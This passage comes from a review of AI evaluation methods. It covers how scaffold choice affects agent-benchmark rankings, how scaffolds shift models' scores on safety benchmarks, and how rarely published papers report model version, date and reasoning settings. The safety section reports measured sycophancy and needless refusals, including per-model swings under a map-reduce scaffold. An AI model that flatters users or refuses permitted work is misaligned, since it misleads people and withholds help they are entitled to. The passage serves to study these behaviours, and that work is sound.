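Hardy and colleagues' estimates agree with Ndzomga's result but limit what it shows. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. The estimated agreement between two scaffolds on the same models and tasks was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. Each benchmark used only two or three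 scaffolds, so the intervals are wide. The one for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running every benchmark in full. Someone choosing a finished product doesn't need to do this, because the model and scaffold come together and existing rankings of such pairs are already reliable.

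### Scaffolds and safety scores

Starace also cites a study in which scaffolds had little effect, Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored answers. On average, scores with ReAct and with a scaffold that uses a second model call as critic were within 2 points of the scores for direct answers.

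The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate model calls answer them and then combines the results. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the calls were answering open-ended questions. Gringras then asked the same questions with and without options, and scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. When the format stayed the same, a simpler scaffold that gave the whole question to three calls barely changed the scores.

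Most of these scaffolds did little. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, but used any of them in only about a quarter of its answers. In the rest, the model answered once, much as it would without a scaffold. GAIA questions require outside information, so a scaffold can matter far more there. The difference in format is also partly a difference in scoring, because a fixed rule marked the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge marked the open ones.

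The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score worsened by 16.8 points, while the score of Llama 4, Meta's open model, improved by 18.8 points. The ranking also changed with the question format, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 the least sycophantic on open ones.

Such scores cannot be treated as lower bounds. A model that solves a task in one set-up has shown that it can, but a model that gives unbiased answers in one set-up may still give biased ones in another. Someone who wants assurance needs to know the model's worst plausible result, not its result with the best prompt. Gringras recommends testing each configuration that people will actually use.

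### What published evaluations leave out

Readers could allow for these effects if papers described their set-ups. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited whether papers do. The September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. A language model extracted the set-up details from the abstracts and, for about a quarter of the papers, from the full text.

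One study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the best model each paper tested with the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, the best model a paper tested was most often GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024.

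The size of that gap depends largely on assumed evaluation dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other evaluations took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. The median gap was 3.52 among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, but those papers may be unusually careful, so their figure may not apply to the rest. The published evaluations trail the best models under every assumption, but the exact margin is uncertain without the dates.

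Most papers also leave out part of the set-up. Among the papers that tested a model capable of built-in reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Only 1.2% of the full texts gave every configuration detail that applied to their model. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. If such an abstract reports that AI cannot do a task, the reader cannot tell how much effort went into getting the model to do it.

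An old model or a missing detail does not make a result wrong. The audit did not rerun any experiments, and it found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its items include the exact model version, the provider, the evaluation date, the reasoning setting and effort, the tools, the scaffold, the prompting strategy and the number of runs. The two propose that journals reject any paper that omits the model version, the reasoning setting (where one exists), or a statement of whether the paper is about the best models available or a particular cheaper kind. A separate specification of the checklist instead bases rejection on a missing model version or evaluation date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled these rules.

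Reporting the three items would take about two sentences in a methods section. They would let readers place a result in time, but not judge how close it came to the model's limit. For that, readers would also need to know how many prompts and scaffolds the researchers tried, what data they used to choose among them and how they scored the answers. None of the 13 headings covers the search effort or the scoring rule, though both can change a ranking of models.
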